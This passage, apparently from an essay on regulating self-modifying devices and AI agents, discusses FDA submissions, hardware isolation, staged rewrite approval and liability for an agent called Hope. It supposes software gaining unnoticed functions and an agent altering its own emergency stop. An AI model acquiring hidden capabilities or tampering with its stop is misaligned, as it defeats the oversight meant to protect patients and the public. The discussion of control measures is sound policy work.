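New abilities are harder to handle. In the FDA's example, the manufacturer noticed that the monitor could predict instability and decided to advertise this, which required a new submission. Software that rewrites itself might acquire a function that nobody notices or advertises, and a test of the old functions would not reveal it. Limits like those in the Machinery Regulation are more useful here because they apply to functions nobody has thought of. If separate hardware prevents the monitor from sending commands to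 other equipment, the monitor cannot start controlling a drug pump, whatever code it writes.

Manufacturers could also set different rules for different kinds of change. The software might adjust settings within a tested range by itself. It might install faster code if a separate checker had verified a proof that the new code always gives the same results as the old. Any other rewrite could run only in a test copy until the manufacturer had collected enough rewrites for one new submission. The device would improve more slowly than if the software installed every rewrite immediately, but patients would not be exposed to unauthorised changes.

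All this requires a stable purpose and a way to measure whether the product still serves it. A heart monitor has both, but Hope, the Ouroboros agent that talks to the public, has no single task with a pass mark. A regulator could still forbid such an agent to spend money above a limit or alter its emergency stop, but could not write a useful list of the improvements it may make. The law would have to rely more on liability, which remains available because approval of a product does not generally protect its manufacturer from claims. Under the new directive, legal compliance is a defence only if the legal requirements themselves caused the defect. A manufacturer whose agent passes every required test and then injures someone may still have to pay, so it has a reason to look for dangers that the tests leave out.
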